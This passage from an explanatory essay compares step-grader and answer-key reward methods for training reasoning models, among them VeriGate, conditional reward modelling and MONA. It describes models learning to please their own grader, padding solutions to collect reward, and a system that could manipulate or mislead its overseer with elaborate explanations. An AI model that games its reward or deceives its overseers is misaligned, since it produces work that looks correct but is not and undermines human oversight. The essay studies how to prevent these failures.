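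Adding the step grader to the answer key raised average accuracy by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. The headline improvements that Agrawal and colleagues report, about 20% and 12%, look larger because they are averages of the relative gains on each set. On one of the sets, the larger model's gain is consistent with three more correct answers out of 83. A newer form of GRPO that used only the answer key averaged 26.6% accuracy with the smaller model, so a developer might get more than half of that model's gain without a step grader.

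The case for the step grader is stronger on the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 problems that the smaller model still got wrong on every attempt after one pass of training, and trained new copies on those alone. Average accuracy on the six sets was 14.9% with the answer key, 23.4% with multiplied step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. Training with the key on problems the model almost never solved may have lowered its accuracy, which can't be checked because the comparison omits the untrained model's scores. Still, imperfect step scores were apparently more useful than a key that almost never produced a reward.

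A second step grader, which had played no part in the training, also scored the trained models. The model trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 from its own grader but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both models gave correct final answers less than 2% of the time in this test. The first model had evidently learned what its own grader scores highly. The second grader makes mistakes too, so its higher score for VeriGate's model doesn't prove that the reasoning was better, but a large disagreement between graders is a useful warning that a model may have overfitted to one of them.

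VeriGate may reward padding on problems where training relies on the step grader, because it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If every step scores 0.9, the first step of a ten-step solution gets 9, compared with 4.5 in a five-step solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all these totals by the same amount for every solution to a problem doesn't affect training. The proof doesn't cover padding, or a phrase the grader scores highly, that appears in only some of the eight solutions.

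### Tying the step scores to the final answer

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, conditional reward modelling, makes padding less attractive. Let h(t) be the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t, given that it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" here means reaching a point from which the solution no longer arrives at the right answer. For a solution with T steps, the probability of a right answer is

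(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that no step goes wrong. A step with a 1% chance of being the first to go wrong gets about −0.01, and one with a 20% chance gets about −0.22. No step can get more than zero, so adding steps cannot raise the total unless it changes the grader's estimates for other steps. Repeating a sentence usually lowers the total. An empty sentence would get the highest possible total if the grader gave it no chance of going wrong, so the grader has to be trained to count stopping without an answer as going wrong.

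When choosing among 128 solutions, the new grader was right 56.6% of the time in tests with Qwen2.5-3B, two points better than the ordinary step grader. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 50.6% of the time, three points better than the ordinary grader.

Labels that located the first mistake made the new grader harder to fool, which agrees with the comparison between Lightman's small graders. In the Qwen tests, the new grader's accuracy without these labels fell from 47.0% with 8 solutions to 38.2% with 128. With a tenth of the labels, it fell only from 52.4% to 47.6%, and with all of them it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

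The benefit carried over to training. A model rewarded only by the new grader averaged 48.5% on six sets of problems, compared with 36.9% for a model rewarded by the ordinary step grader. Zhang and colleagues presumably measured the 36.9% before that model's accuracy collapsed. Adding an answer key raised the average only to 49.7%. Results on individual sets are noisy. On AIME 2024, the model without the key scored 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) and the one with it scored 33.3% (10 of 30). The main results don't include a model trained on the answer key alone, although the researchers say performance was similar in a separate comparison.

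The new grader still depends on answer keys. It was trained on steps that were labeled automatically, by testing whether solutions continued from each step reach the known answer. No one judged whether the steps were valid. In effect, the grader applies what it learned from answer keys to new problems. This is useful where developers have keys for similar problems, but it doesn't help with the forecasts and policy questions that interested Ought.

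### Training the grader on its own mistakes

A developer can also use the solutions that fool a grader to improve it. When choosing solutions for their human labellers, Lightman and colleagues favoured those that their current step grader rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The grader had to be wrong about at least one step in nearly all of these. In their experiments with small graders, this method needed about 2.6 times less data for the same improvement.

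This method also depends on the answer key, because a wrong final answer reveals that the grader has missed something, and a proof has no such signal. As new labels arrived, the researchers also tried to retrain the small grader that selected the examples, but the process was unstable and brought no improvement. So they could find the grader's mistakes efficiently, but had not shown that repeated correction would keep up with a model learning to exploit the grader.

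DeepSeek avoided step graders for the reasons given earlier and used answer keys for problems that have them, a choice that the VeriGate results broadly support. For proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a grader that judges the whole proof and names its flaws, and a second check on whether those flaws are real. Without that check, a grader trained only to give the right score could make up the flaws it names, much as the critic in one of the debate experiments learned to attack everything. But the check can't catch flaws that the grader misses, so a model trained against the pair can still be rewarded for proofs that contain them.

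### When the steps are actions

MONA, the Google DeepMind method described earlier, rewards each action only by an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes how a developer might do this with a system that acts in the world. The system thinks, perhaps for hours, without access to the internet or to people, then proposes an action, such as sending an email. In a small fraction of cases, the developers pause the system before it acts and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives. They use this judgment to train only the thinking that led to the latest proposal. Nothing the system does in the real world enters the training signal, so training can't reinforce a harmful action for turning out to be profitable.

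In a similar experiment on arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues had a model propose 96 versions of each next step, keep the one that the step grader scored highest and continue from there. This method treated each step as a separate task and got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for their best method. The gap is probably small because a correct step in a school word problem usually brings the answer closer.

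The overseer's task is much harder when the value of an action depends on what happens later. Uesato and colleagues mention the design of computer chips, where outcome rewards can use the finished layout's power consumption and area. To reward each design decision, an overseer would need to know how it affects the whole chip before the layout is finished. If a good design begins with a choice that looks odd, the overseer may reject it and the system will learn not to propose it, whereas ordinary outcome training could discover that it works.

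The overseer therefore has to recognise good actions without waiting for their results, even when the system understands the task better. According to the essay, this could greatly reduce the system's ability, perhaps so much that it could do nothing significant. But the essay assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and says its conclusions may not apply to systems built from language models.

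The overseer also has to resist persuasion. The essay predicts that the system's explanations of its proposals will become more elaborate over time and start to include subtle manipulation, or false information where the auditors can't check the facts. Comparing forecasts with outcomes could expose some of this. But if the developers use those comparisons to retrain the overseer, outcomes will again influence the rewards, and the system could later be rewarded for actions that make outcomes look better than they are.

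The Skywork grader in Tiwari's experiment was also a forecaster. MONA might not have prevented that failure, because the model only had to write text that the grader rated too highly and didn't need to plan how to influence later rewards.
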